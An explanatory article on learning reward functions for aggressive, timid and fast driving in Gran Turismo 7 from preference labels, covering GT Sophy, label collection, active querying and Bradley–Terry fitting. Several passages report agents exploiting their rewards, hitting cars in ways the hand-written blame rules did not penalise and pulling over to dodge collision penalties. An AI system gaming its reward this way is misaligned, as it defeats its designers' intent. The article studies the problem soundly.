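# Learning reward functions for aggressive, timid and other driving styles from preference data

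## Racing agents, reward functions and driving style

Preference-based reward learning trains a machine when people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot specify it. People compare pairs of recordings and choose the one they prefer. A program fits a scoring formula, called the reward function, to match their choices as closely as possible. Another program then practises until its behaviour earns a high score. The wanted behaviour might be a driving style such as aggressive driving, which most people can recognise when comparing two drives but very few could write a formula to produce.

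In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), most of them at Sony AI, applied the method to Gran Turismo 7, a PlayStation racing simulator. They learned separate reward functions for fast, aggressive and timid driving.

### How a racing agent learns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, here the program that drives, by trial and error. Each action gets a numerical score for its immediate result, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions with good long-run results become more likely.

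*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, Sony's earlier racing agent, built for Gran Turismo Sport, the game before Gran Turismo 7. Ten times a second, the agent received a state and chose an action. The state contained the position, velocity and acceleration of its own car and of nearby cars, and roughly the next six seconds of track, represented as 60 points along each edge and along the centre line. The action was a pair of numbers between -1 and 1, one for the throttle or brake and one for the steering. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. GT Sophy's policy was a neural network that produced a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent drew one. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over a whole drive.

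After every action the reward function assigns a number to the step. The return of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers, with later ones counting for less:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. Muslimani and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9896 for Gran Turismo 7. At GT Sophy's ten steps a second, a reward between six and seven seconds away has half the weight of an immediate one. A reward that comes minutes later, such as one for crossing the finish line in third place, has almost no direct weight in an early decision.

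Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Both projects use quantile regression soft actor-critic (QR-SAC), which trains two kinds of network together. The critic estimates how much future reward an action will bring. The actor is the policy itself, and it shifts towards actions the critic rates highly. Starting from scratch, GT Sophy could get round a track within a few hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference set. It then trained for at least nine more days, and more than 45,000 hours of driving, to shave off tenths of a second. The engineers chose the reward and the situations to practise in, but did not program how to take a corner or when to pass.

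### The reward as a weighted sum

The Gran Turismo rewards are sums. Each term takes one measured quantity, a reward feature, and multiplies it by a fixed number, its reward weight. Muslimani and colleagues used a hand-set version as their baseline, the default reward. For races against other cars it has this form:

$$r = 1.0\,\phi_{\text{progress}} + 0.5\,\phi_{\text{overtaking}} - 0.5\,\phi_{\text{collision}} + \text{other terms}$$

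In a time trial, where the car is alone on the track, the reward omits the overtaking and collision terms and keeps the weight of 1.0 on progress. The other terms follow GT Sophy's reward, which included penalties for leaving the course and hitting walls, and a few more are added to make the racing more robust.

Progress is the distance the car has advanced along the track since the previous step. The program finds the point on the track's centre line nearest to the car, measures how far along the line that point is, and subtracts the distance measured at the previous step.

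The overtaking feature covers every opponent up to 20 metres behind the agent or up to 40 metres ahead of it. The program adds up how much the agent has gained or lost along the track relative to each of these cars since the previous step. The name is a little misleading, because the reward can change without any overtaking. An agent is rewarded for closing a gap from 35 metres to 30, for example, and penalised when a pursuer is catching up.

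The collision feature is the squared difference between the agent's velocity and the opponent's at the moment they touch. Because of the square, an impact at five times the relative speed costs twenty-five times as much. The weight is negative, so the term is a penalty. (Where Muslimani and colleagues list learned weights, they drop the minus sign and give the size of the penalty.)

In an invented example, a car travelling at 50 metres a second advances 5 metres in a tenth of a second and earns 5 for progress. If it is gaining 2 metres a second on one car ahead, the overtaking term adds 0.1. A touch at a relative speed of 2 metres a second subtracts 2, while a hit at 10 metres a second subtracts 50, which cancels a full second of progress. A higher overtaking weight, or a collision weight closer to zero, makes contact worth the penalty. Muslimani and colleagues let the preference data set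 these two weights when they taught aggressive and timid driving.

The reward includes an overtaking term because rewarding progress alone did not teach the agent to race opponents. Wurman and colleagues found that an agent behind a fast enough opponent would learn to follow rather than pass, because it could collect large rewards for progress without risking a crash.

### Speed has a clock

Lap speed can be measured objectively. In July 2021, three of the world's top players each tried and failed to beat GT Sophy's time on one track. Their times were 107.964 seconds against the agent's 106.417 on Dragon Trail Seaside, 114.466 against 114.249 on Autodrome Lago Maggiore, and 194.888 against 193.080 on Circuit de la Sarthe. The gap at Maggiore was only about a fifth of a second, but the agent was still unambiguously faster. Researchers can also use lap times to find mistakes in the reward.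 When Wurman and colleagues removed the penalty for leaving the course, lap times got worse, which is a good reason to keep it.

No instrument measures how aggressive a driver is. Racing, on real tracks and in simulators, relies on stewards, who review incidents and hand out penalties. Some accidental contact is normal and acceptable. Wurman and colleagues describe the rules as ambiguous and the judgements as heavily dependent on context, such as how the contact affected the other car in the next few seconds. The game tells the agent that two cars touched, but not whether anyone deserved a penalty. Two careful people can disagree about the same replay, and no measurement will show that one of them is wrong.

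Alisa Devlic, a research scientist on the project, recalls in Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) that the team had neither precisely defined rules of etiquette nor a dataset to learn them from. Instead, it had a reward with eight hand-tuned components and the opinions of people who raced against the resulting agent.

### GT Sophy, too aggressive and too timid

*Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the Sony AI engineers' own account, describes an early agent that was too polite. In the first tests against skilled players at Polyphony Digital, the agent sometimes braked around other cars and gave way when they came near, because its reward penalised every collision, whoever caused it. To show the effect clearly, the team trained one agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone to go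 by, and then drove alone, which was a sensible response to its reward.

The obvious fix was to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. The team considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions, so the engineers wrote rules by hand, based on conversations with stewards. Under every version of the rules, the agent found ways to hit other cars without being penalised. Just over a week before the first public event, held on 2 July 2021, an internal test showed the agents pushing opponents out of the way and blocking too hard. The feedback was that such agents would be thrown out of the actual event for poor sportsmanship.

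With a week left, the team changed the reward to include a small penalty for any contact and a larger one for hitting another car from behind. For the Sarthe track it added a third, for contact that the agent had probably caused. The retrained agents were not disqualified, but they lost to four of the best human players, 86 points to 70, partly because they were timid. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) describes the last lap at Sarthe, where a GT Sophy car passed Tomoaki Yamanaka, then braked and let him through when he challenged it on the final straight. The agents had also been slowing down whenever a rival was about 40 to 80 metres ahead, too far away to be a danger. Michael Spranger of Sony AI told Digital Trends that the team had heard its agent was too aggressive and then lost because it was "not aggressive enough and timid".

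Before the rematch on 21 October, the team added a test that recreated Yamanaka's pass and checked candidate policies for timidness and braking. GT Sophy won 104 to 52. The better balance may not fully explain the win, since the team had also enlarged the network, improved the training opponents and added new practice situations.

The reward accounted for a good part of this. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalty from the final reward, the agents became notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged the results much too unsportsmanlike. Training opponents also affect driving style. Sony AI traced the braking in July partly to practice opponents that could not catch up once they had fallen behind, which left the agent with little experience of being passed. In a separate comparison, Sony AI trained five agents against each of three sets of opponents.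 Agents that had trained only against the built-in opponents, the preprogrammed drivers that come with the game, were responsible for many collisions. Agents that had trained against aggressive opponents avoided other cars and stopped being competitive. Learning a reward from preference data therefore addresses one of several causes of driving style.

### One team's "aggressive" and "timid"

To label driving styles, Muslimani and colleagues describe aggressive driving as having more collisions and more departures from the track, which may lead to more frequent attempts to overtake. Timid drivers tend to keep their distance from other cars and so have fewer of these events. The team's domain experts ranked race videos on a single scale from timid to aggressive.

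One team made these definitions for one game, and other people would define the styles differently. The testers of 2021 complained about blocking, which is plainly aggressive but need not involve colliding, leaving the track or trying to overtake. A clumsy driver who accidentally slides off the track and runs into people scores high on two of the three indicators. The definition also groups the assertive racing that GT Sophy's engineers wanted with the recklessness they were trying to remove. Its advantage is that a program can count everything in it. But when Muslimani and colleagues report that an agent drives aggressively, they mean that it does more of these things, and a steward or a rival might not call that aggressive.

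### From labels to a driving policy

The experiments in Gran Turismo 7 went through four steps.

1. The team collected trajectories and produced preference labels for them, each recording that one drive of a pair fitted the wanted style better than the other. For aggressive and timid driving the labels came from people watching videos; for fast driving, lap times supplied them.
2. A fitting procedure adjusted the reward weights so that, as far as possible, the preferred drive of each pair had the higher return. It touched only the weights that seemed relevant: progress for fast driving, overtaking and collision for the other two styles. Every other weight kept its hand-set value.
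3. QR-SAC trained a new policy from each fitted reward on Circuit de la Sarthe. The labelled drives used 19 cars, and the policy had to learn to drive all 552 in the game.
4. The team measured how the policies drove. For fast driving it looked at lap times and unfinished laps. For aggressive and timid driving it started the agent in last place behind 19 built-in opponents, ran three laps, and recorded collisions, departures from the track, overtaking attempts and finishing position.

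Even if the reward ranks every labelled drive correctly after the second step, it can still train a policy with the wrong style, because training pushes the policy towards whatever earns a high return, including behaviour that none of the labelled drives contained. GT Sophy's hand-written blame rules, which came out of conversations with stewards, failed in a similar way. Their problems appeared only after an agent had trained on them.

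## How comparisons of driving are collected

Before anyone can say which of two drives is more aggressive, somebody has to produce drives that differ in aggressiveness. An agent trained on one reward tends to race in one way. Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained agents on slightly modified versions of GT Sophy's reward and collected races from those. (A single style-conditioned agent, which takes the wanted style as an extra input, could supply a similar range. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, describe one for Gran Turismo 7.)

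### From 79 races to 118 labels

Every race was three laps of the 13.6-kilometre Circuit de la Sarthe. The agent started last, with 19 opponents spaced evenly ahead of it. The team collected races in 19 cars, because using every car in the game would have taken too much computation. It chose cars spread evenly over the game's Performance Points, a measure of how powerful and fast a car is.

The first batch had 45 races in nine groups of five. Within a group, the agent drove the same car against the same kind of opponent. The opponents were copies of the agent in four of the groups and the game's built-in opponents in the other five. The team threw out two races that the agent didn't finish. The second batch had 36 races in twelve groups of three, all against built-in opponents. Two cars appeared in both batches, so the 21 groups cover 19 cars.

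Domain experts watched the videos and ranked the races in each group from most aggressive to most timid. The team then split each ranking of $n$ races into $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.

| Races in the group | Pairs per group | Groups | Pairs in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 70 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| | | **21** | **118** |

(The total also confirms that the two unfinished races came from different groups. Had they come from the same one, there would be 119 pairs.)

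The 118 labels are not independent, because only 58 of them compare neighbours in a ranking and the other 60 follow from those by logic. If race A is more aggressive than B, and B more than C, then A is more aggressive than C. One mistake can therefore produce several wrong labels. For example, an expert who ranks the most timid of five races as the most aggressive gets four labels wrong.

Ranking is still a sensible way to save an expert's time. The default agent's best laps in time trials average about 276 seconds, so a three-lap race lasts very roughly 14 minutes, and 79 of them make about 18 hours of video. Showing the 118 pairs one at a time would mean 236 viewings, or some 54 hours. (These are upper estimates, since an expert can skip through the dull parts or remember a race from the last pair.)

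Besides multiplying mistakes, ranking hides inconsistent judgments. A person who judges pairs separately will sometimes call race A more aggressive than B, B more than C, and C more than A, which a ranking can't record. Such cycles make it harder to fit a reward, but they are also a useful sign that the three races are hard to tell apart or that the person is attending to something different each time.

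Rating each drive on its own takes even less effort. For two simulated robot tasks, Reacher and Hopper, Muslimani and colleagues reused data in which people had scored each video, and they turned every pair of unequal scores into a preference label. One participant's 159 ratings became 11,181 labels. This method requires a score of 6 to mean the same thing at the end of a long session as it did at the start. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), adds two more forms of feedback: picking the best of several drives, and comparing two drives on a scale that records how strong the preference is. *STAGE* (2026) used pairwise comparisons to give driving data a continuous style value instead of a category.

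### Why each group has one car

The grouping surely makes labelling easier, which is the reason Muslimani and colleagues give for it. It also prevents differences between cars from being mistaken for differences in driving style. Suppose the same policy races twice, once in a slow car and once in a fast one. The fast car closes on its rivals sooner, so its overtaking total is higher. It may also hit them harder, which raises the collision feature. A label comparing the two races would partly reflect the difference between the cars, but the fitting procedure would still use it to set the reward weights.

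The kind of opponent matters for a similar reason. An aggressive agent racing against copies of itself gets hit as well as hitting others, so its race will look rougher than if it drove the same way against the built-in opponents.

Grouping also means that the experts' rankings cover fewer than 4% of the 3,081 possible pairs among the 79 races. No label compares races in different cars, so the data can't show whether the most timid race in a supercar is calmer than the most timid race in a hatchback. The fitted weights nevertheless apply to every car in the game, which seems a reasonable assumption but can't be tested with these labels.

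### What the experts saw

Muslimani and colleagues write in their main text that the preferences followed the behavioural indicators they use to define the two styles. In the appendix, they write that the experts received no metadata and judged from the videos alone. Both statements can be true if the experts looked for the indicators in the videos, but Muslimani and colleagues do not specify what instructions the experts had.

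The meaning of the labels depends on whether the experts were given criteria or used their own sense of aggression. If they were told to look for collisions and excursions, they were counting events slightly unreliably, and a program with access to the game's data could have counted them better. If they used their own sense of aggression, they may have noticed things that such a count would miss, such as the difference between a lunge and a well-judged pass, but their labels would also reflect personal taste.

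Muslimani and colleagues don't say how many experts ranked the races or who they were, so we don't know whose taste the rankings would reflect. In their separate experiments with Lunar Lander, a simple game of landing a spacecraft, one author judged 148 pairs of video clips, also without seeing any numbers. If one person ranked all the races too, the labels are consistent but reflect only that person's idea of each style. If several people split the groups between them, "aggressive" may mean something slightly different from one car to the next.

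### Fast driving, labelled by lap time

For the fast style, the game's built-in drivers produced 56 solo drives in the same 19 cars, and a program labelled the drive with the shorter lap time in each pair as preferred. The main text describes a random sample of pairs, while the appendix describes random groups of five drives, ranked by lap time, with repeated pairs removed. This produced 1,429 labels, or 93% of the 1,540 possible pairs.

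There are twelve times as many fast labels as expert labels, and they came from fewer drives, took almost no effort to collect and contain no inconsistencies. But they provide less than twelve times the evidence. The set includes 93% of all possible pairs, so most of them must compare different cars. If the 56 drives were spread evenly over the 19 cars, only about 55 of the possible pairs would compare two drives in the same car. In the rest, a shorter lap may mostly show which car has the higher Performance Points. The fast labels therefore mix the effects of car and driver, the same problem that the grouping removed from the aggressive and timid labels.

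The two datasets also test different things. The fast labels test whether a fitting procedure can recover an objective that a clock already measures, and only the 118 labels from the experts involve human judgement about style.

### Choosing which pair to show

Muslimani and colleagues collected all their labels before fitting anything. Active querying instead uses the answers so far to choose which pair a person sees next. Bıyık's motivation for this is that a single comparison carries very little information, at most one yes or no about a whole drive, and people's time is valuable.

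An active method keeps a probability for every candidate set of reward weights. It also needs a formula, usually the Bradley–Terry model explained in the next section, for how likely a person with given weights is to choose each drive in a pair. Before each question, the program goes through many candidate pairs and calculates how much the answer to each is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights.

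An expert might use "aggressive" to mean mainly closing in on rivals or mainly being willing to hit them. Comparing a drive that does both with one that does neither won't show which meaning the expert has in mind, because the answer would be the same either way. It is much better to compare a drive that closes in on rivals cleanly with one that hits them and gains nothing, because the answer would depend on the meaning.

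How to score "expect to learn" is a little subtle. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, used a measure called volume removed, which is the total probability that an answer is expected to take away from the candidate weights. If the current belief gives a probability $p$ that the person will choose drive A, the expected volume removed by a plain comparison works out as

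$$p(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p)$$

which is largest when $p$ is one half. So the program looks for pairs whose answer it can't predict. Unfortunately, two identical drives also have $p = 1/2$. The person can only flip a coin, nobody learns anything, and yet the pair gets the top score.

Mutual information avoids this by subtracting the part of the unpredictability that comes from the person:

$$I(a; w \mid q) = H(a \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(a \mid w, q)\big]$$

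Here $q$ is the pair, $a$ the answer, $w$ the reward weights, and $H$ the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The expectation is over the current belief about the weights. For two identical drives, the answer has one bit of entropy whether or not the weights are known, so the score is zero. A pair scores well only if the candidate weights give confident but conflicting predictions. Bıyık's thesis covers both measures, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a method for robots, chooses its pairs by mutual information.

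Choosing comparisons well can greatly reduce the number needed. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) applies this idea to controllers that plan a short way ahead and optimise an objective at every step. In its numerical tests, a controller learned from 20 well-chosen comparisons performed close to one learned from 280, although its largest control input was on average 10% higher. The paper also tries generating new drives for each comparison instead of choosing from a fixed pool. *CRED* (2026) chooses the environment as well. In racing, that would mean choosing the car, the opponents and the stretch of track for which two candidate rewards lead to visibly different driving.

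Generating drives on demand looks impractical for Gran Turismo 7, because a drive that is optimal for a new reward requires a newly trained policy, and GT Sophy took days to train. Choosing from existing races is easy. However, the experts had already labelled every pair within every group, so selecting among those pairs carefully could have saved them some work but not given them more information.

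Active querying introduces its own bias because it selects pairs using only the features already in the reward. Suppose two drives are equal on every measured feature, but one crowds a rival without touching it and the other leaves room. All candidate weights then give each drive a 50% chance of being preferred, so the mutual information is zero and the program will never show the pair, though an expert might find it the most informative of all. A random sample would occasionally include such a pair. The selected pairs are also unrepresentative of ordinary driving, so a reward that matches the expert's choices on 90% of them may not match 90% of the expert's choices on pairs from normal races.

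### Asking which feature mattered

A person who has just chosen a drive usually knows something about why. Basu and colleagues put this to use in 2018 by adding one question to each comparison: which feature was most responsible for the preference? Their simulated road car had a reward with seven features, among them speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. They assumed that people tend to name the feature with the largest weighted difference between the two drives:

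$$P(f \mid \theta, q) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Phi_f(A) - \Phi_f(B)|\big)$$

where $\theta_f$ is the weight of feature $f$, $\Phi_f$ is its total over a drive, and $\beta$ says how reliably people identify the right one.

Asking experts which feature decided their choice would suit the Gran Turismo labels. A drive that closes in on more rivals often hits more of them too, so a preference for it doesn't by itself show which of the two reward weights explains the choice. An answer such as "the collisions" would identify the weight.

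Basu and colleagues tested the idea on ten students, all with at least a year's driving experience. Each student answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with the extra question, and the program learned one reward from each set. The students then watched two drives in each of ten new situations, one optimal for each reward, and 74% of the time they chose the drive based on the comparisons with the extra question. They also rated the extra questions as useful. Both methods used the same number of pairs, but the extra questions gave the program more answers to learn from, so some of the advantage comes from the additional information. This part of the study did not test whether 40 plain comparisons would have done as well.

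In the pilot, people answered the comparisons more consistently when they were also asked the feature question. The estimate of their reliability, where higher means fewer mistakes, rose from 1.6 to 5.65. Basu and colleagues suspect that the choice of pairs explains part of the increase, because their program tended to choose pairs that differ in only a few features, and such pairs are easier to judge.

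The researchers also let people answer "I don't know", which helped. In a simulation with one set of true weights, the program gave those weights a probability of 0.016 after 40 questions with this option, compared with 0.012 without it. To the researchers' surprise, the program chose worse questions when its model of the person was made more accurate by anticipating such answers, and the probability fell to 0.003.

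The method works only with features that people can understand, as Basu and colleagues acknowledge. Even a familiar name can mislead. An expert who picks "overtaking" from a menu may be thinking only of completed passes, while the weight being adjusted also covers gaps closed. A menu can also lead people to give a specific reason for a choice they made on a general impression, and they can't give a reason that the designers didn't think of.

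Work on reasons has picked up again this year. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) learns from comparisons accompanied by rationales. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people can attach several reason labels to the clip they prefer, and the reward model must predict those reasons as well as a reward for each step. *Asking Smarter Questions* deals with the opposite problem, features that a person overlooked. It gives each feature in each question its own attention setting. A setting of zero removes the feature from the calculation, so a choice made without noticing the speed does not affect the weight for speed.

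### Asking during the drive

All of these methods show people finished drives. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) instead asked people about the car's next action during the drive. Their simulated car was on a crowded highway and had five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. In one example, the car is stuck behind a slower vehicle with no room on the left. An aggressive driver would probably pass on the right and a calmer one would slow down. Because the program has not yet determined which kind of passenger it has, it prompts them to choose the next action.

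Before the drive, the program learns how good each action is for many possible sets of preferences. During the drive, it estimates how likely each set is to be the right one, and it asks a question only if the expected value of the information exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, the passenger is equally likely to be aggressive or cautious. Passing is worth 10 to an aggressive passenger and 0 to a cautious one, while slowing down is worth 4 to an aggressive passenger and 8 to a cautious one. Without asking, the car slows down, because that has an expected value of 6 and passing has 5. With a truthful answer, the car can always take the better action, which raises the expected value to 9, so the question is worth 3. On an empty road, where both types of passenger want the same thing, the question is worth nothing, even if the program is very unsure which type is in the car.

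Myers and colleagues tested this on 22 people through a web page. The participants first stated a preferred lane, a preferred speed between 20 and 30 metres a second, and which of the two mattered more to them. They then answered questions over five drives with each of three methods, in random order and without knowing which was which. One method used the value of information, another triggered a question whenever the value of its best action was sufficiently uncertain, and the third triggered questions at random. The ratings are averages on a seven-point scale.

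| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked at the important decision points | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Adapted to my preferences | 5.32 | 5.05 | 4.23 |
| Drove in the way I wanted | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |
| Number of questions | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Repeats of the same question | 0.00 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |

The value-of-information method beat random questions significantly on every rating. Against the uncertainty method, the only significant difference in the ratings was for asking at the important points. The evidence that people preferred the resulting drive to the uncertainty method's is therefore weak, though there is good evidence that the questions annoyed them less, since most of the uncertainty method's questions were repetitive. The objective measures concern lane and speed, which participants had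 written down beforehand and which are much easier to state than a driving style.

The method needs only about eight answers, but Myers and colleagues note that it assumes people give them instantly, which may be too much to expect in city traffic. They also note that people find it hard to compare continuous actions. That would rule out using the method unchanged in Gran Turismo 7, where nobody could say which of two steering values is more timid. Answers are also biased towards the immediate situation. A passenger who says "slow down" behind a particular lorry may prefer calm driving in general, or may only be uneasy about that lorry.

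Some later methods are designed to spare passengers uncomfortable or constant questions. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) still uses passengers' comparisons but starts from a model of how people normally drive, so it mostly avoids trying extreme styles on them. The method was tested in simulation, with a driver model giving the answers. It may take longer to satisfy a passenger with unusual tastes.

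*Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the moments when a human driver takes over from the car. It sorts these takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and uses them to find situations worth labelling, since most driving is too ordinary to show any style. Takeovers require no extra effort to collect, but they leave out every manoeuvre the driver disliked yet tolerated.

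*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures the passenger's emotional response instead of asking which trip they preferred. It assumes that, of two trips, the passenger prefers the one with the higher average emotion score. Passengers no longer have to remember and compare whole trips, but a bad phone call during a smooth ride would count against smooth driving. The tests used simulated passengers, with emotion scores generated from preset profiles, so the tests assumed a link between mood and driving without checking whether it holds for real passengers.

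## Fitting a reward with the Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward function to preference labels requires a rule that links the returns of two drives to the choice between them. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a person prefers drive A to drive B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{G(A)}$ produces the second, which is the logistic function of the difference in returns. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability never reaches 1, so there is always some chance that the person chooses the drive with the lower return.

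### The loss and its gradient

The program looks for reward weights that make the observed choices probable. It measures how badly a set of weights does with the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is

$$L = -\big[\,y \log P + (1-y)\log(1-P)\,\big]$$

Here $P$ is short for $P(A \succ B)$, and $y$ is 1 if the person preferred A and 0 if they preferred B. If the weights gave the actual choice a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The program averages the loss over all the labels.

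When the reward is a weighted sum of features, so is the return: $G(\tau) = \sum_k w_k \Phi_k(\tau)$, where $\Phi_k(\tau)$ is the total of feature $k$ over the drive. The gradient, which shows how the loss changes as each weight increases, is then very simple:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (P - y)\,\big(\Phi_k(A) - \Phi_k(B)\big)$$

The program moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. The step depends on how wrong the prediction was and on how much the two drives differ in that feature. A pair with equal collision totals doesn't change the collision weight at all. (Statisticians will recognise logistic regression. Its loss is convex, so small downhill steps can't get stuck in a poor local solution.)

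### One pair of races

Suppose race A has an overtaking total of 3 and a collision total of 2, and race B has 1 and 0.5. The numbers are invented and much smaller than real ones. With an overtaking weight of 1 and a collision penalty of 0.5, the returns are

$$G(A) = 1 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 2 = 2, \qquad G(B) = 1 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

The difference is 1.25, so the probability that A is the preferred race is $1/(1+e^{-1.25}) \approx 0.78$.

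An expert now labels A as more aggressive, which for an aggressive reward means that A is preferred. The prediction was too low by 0.22. Race A has 2 more overtaking and 1.5 more collision than B, so raising the overtaking weight reduces the loss. Collisions count negatively, so the collision penalty has to fall. The opposite label reverses both changes. One step of size 0.1 gives these results:

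| | Overtaking weight | Collision penalty | Probability that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| After "A is more aggressive" | 1.04 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| After "B is more aggressive" | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The second label moves the weights three and a half times as far because it was the less likely answer under the old weights. The larger step helps if the label is right and does harm if the expert made a mistake. The same ranking can be reversed to fit a timid reward. If A is the more aggressive race, B is preferred, and the weights move as in the last row.

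If enough labels favour the rougher race, the collision penalty falls below zero and becomes a bonus for collisions. Muslimani and colleagues prevented this by keeping both weights between 0 and 15. This limit probably explains why some of the weights they learned for Gran Turismo 7 are at or near zero.

An upper limit is also useful, because if one set of weights already ranks every pair correctly, doubling them widens every difference in return and lowers the loss further, so the weights can keep growing. Muslimani and colleagues also stopped training after 50 passes through the data without improvement. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) describes another remedy, a penalty on large predicted rewards. The final size of the weights matters in Gran Turismo 7 because the weight on progress is fixed. An overtaking weight of 4 makes a gained metre worth twice as much, relative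 to progress, as a weight of 2.

### Three assumptions

The method assumes that people tend to favour the drive with the higher summed reward. The sum does not reflect how events are spread over a race. One hit at a relative speed of 7 metres a second adds about as much to the collision total as twelve touches at 2 metres a second. But an expert might find the single hit far more aggressive, or excuse it as an accident and object to the touches.

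The fitted reward also depends on whether the program discounts later rewards when it adds them up. Muslimani and colleagues print the Bradley–Terry formula with a plain sum, without the discount factor they use in training. With that factor, the first 30 seconds would carry about 96% of the weight, though the experts judged whole races. A plain sum covers the whole race, but progress over a completed lap always adds up to the length of the track, so a fast lap and a slow lap get the same total. To reward speed, the program needs to discount the sum or compare drives cut to the same duration.

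The second assumption is that people make more mistakes on close pairs. This is plausible, and Muslimani and colleagues expect label errors to vary between pairs for the same reason. But in the formula, the error rate depends only on the difference in return. Difficulty probably also depends on how many features differ, as Basu and colleagues suspected. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses only pairs that differ in at most two features.

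The size of the returns also affects the implied rate of labelling errors. With the default Gran Turismo weights, one hard collision can separate the returns of two races by 50. The formula then gives a mistaken label a probability of about $10^{-22}$, far below any realistic human error rate. The fit can raise this probability only by shrinking the weights. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* addresses this in its simulated labellers by scaling each reward until the average Bradley–Terry probability is 0.9.

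Finally, the features must be sufficient to express the style. Muslimani and colleagues state this assumption for Lunar Lander, but it is harder to accept for aggressive driving. Their description of the style includes leaving the track, yet the program adjusts only the overtaking and collision weights. If an expert ranks a race as more aggressive because the car kept running over the grass, the program can fit that label only by changing those two weights. If cars that leave the track also tend to close on more rivals, the overtaking weight will rise even though the expert's judgement had nothing to do with overtaking.

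### Regret instead of return

The assumption about summed reward has a serious rival. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how well the agent acted in the situation it was in. Their measure is regret. For a clip $\sigma$ in a world without chance, it is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

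where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return that any policy could collect from state $s$ onwards. Regret is the amount the agent threw away between the start of the clip and the end, and it is zero if every action was optimal. The preference probability is again a logistic function, but now of the difference in regret, with the lower regret preferred.

Their driving example has two short clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. With invented numbers:

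| | Best possible return at the start | Reward during the clip | Best possible return at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Escaping with a scrape | 20 | -5 | 25 | 0 |

The car heading for the wall collects 15 more reward, so the usual model predicts that people will almost certainly prefer it. The regret model predicts the opposite preference, which most people would surely share.

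Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. Participants learned the game's rewards as sums of money and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. Both models used the game's true reward, with a scaling factor fitted to the answers. Regret predicted answers left out of the fitting better than summed reward did, but neither model predicted them well. The cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, against 0.69 for a coin toss, which means the models assigned the actual answers a typical probability of about 57% and 54% respectively.

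Knox and colleagues then learned rewards from the same answers. With small training sets, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model. With large ones, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though regret usually did slightly better. The summed-reward model had an advantage in this comparison because some of the pairs had been collected specifically to help it.

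Switching to regret could change a lot for short clips of driving, because a clip might end just as a car dives into a closing gap, after it has earned its overtaking reward and before any collision. It should change much less for whole races, because the two models agree exactly when both drives begin in the same state, run to a terminal state and involve no chance. The ranked Gran Turismo races come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since the races in a group began alike and ran to the finish.

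Suppose two agents dive into the same kind of gap in a race, but only one rival happens to leave room. The agents' collision totals differ, which makes their summed rewards differ. The full version of regret removes this effect of luck and scores both decisions equally. An expert would probably call both dives aggressive, so regret seems the better description here.

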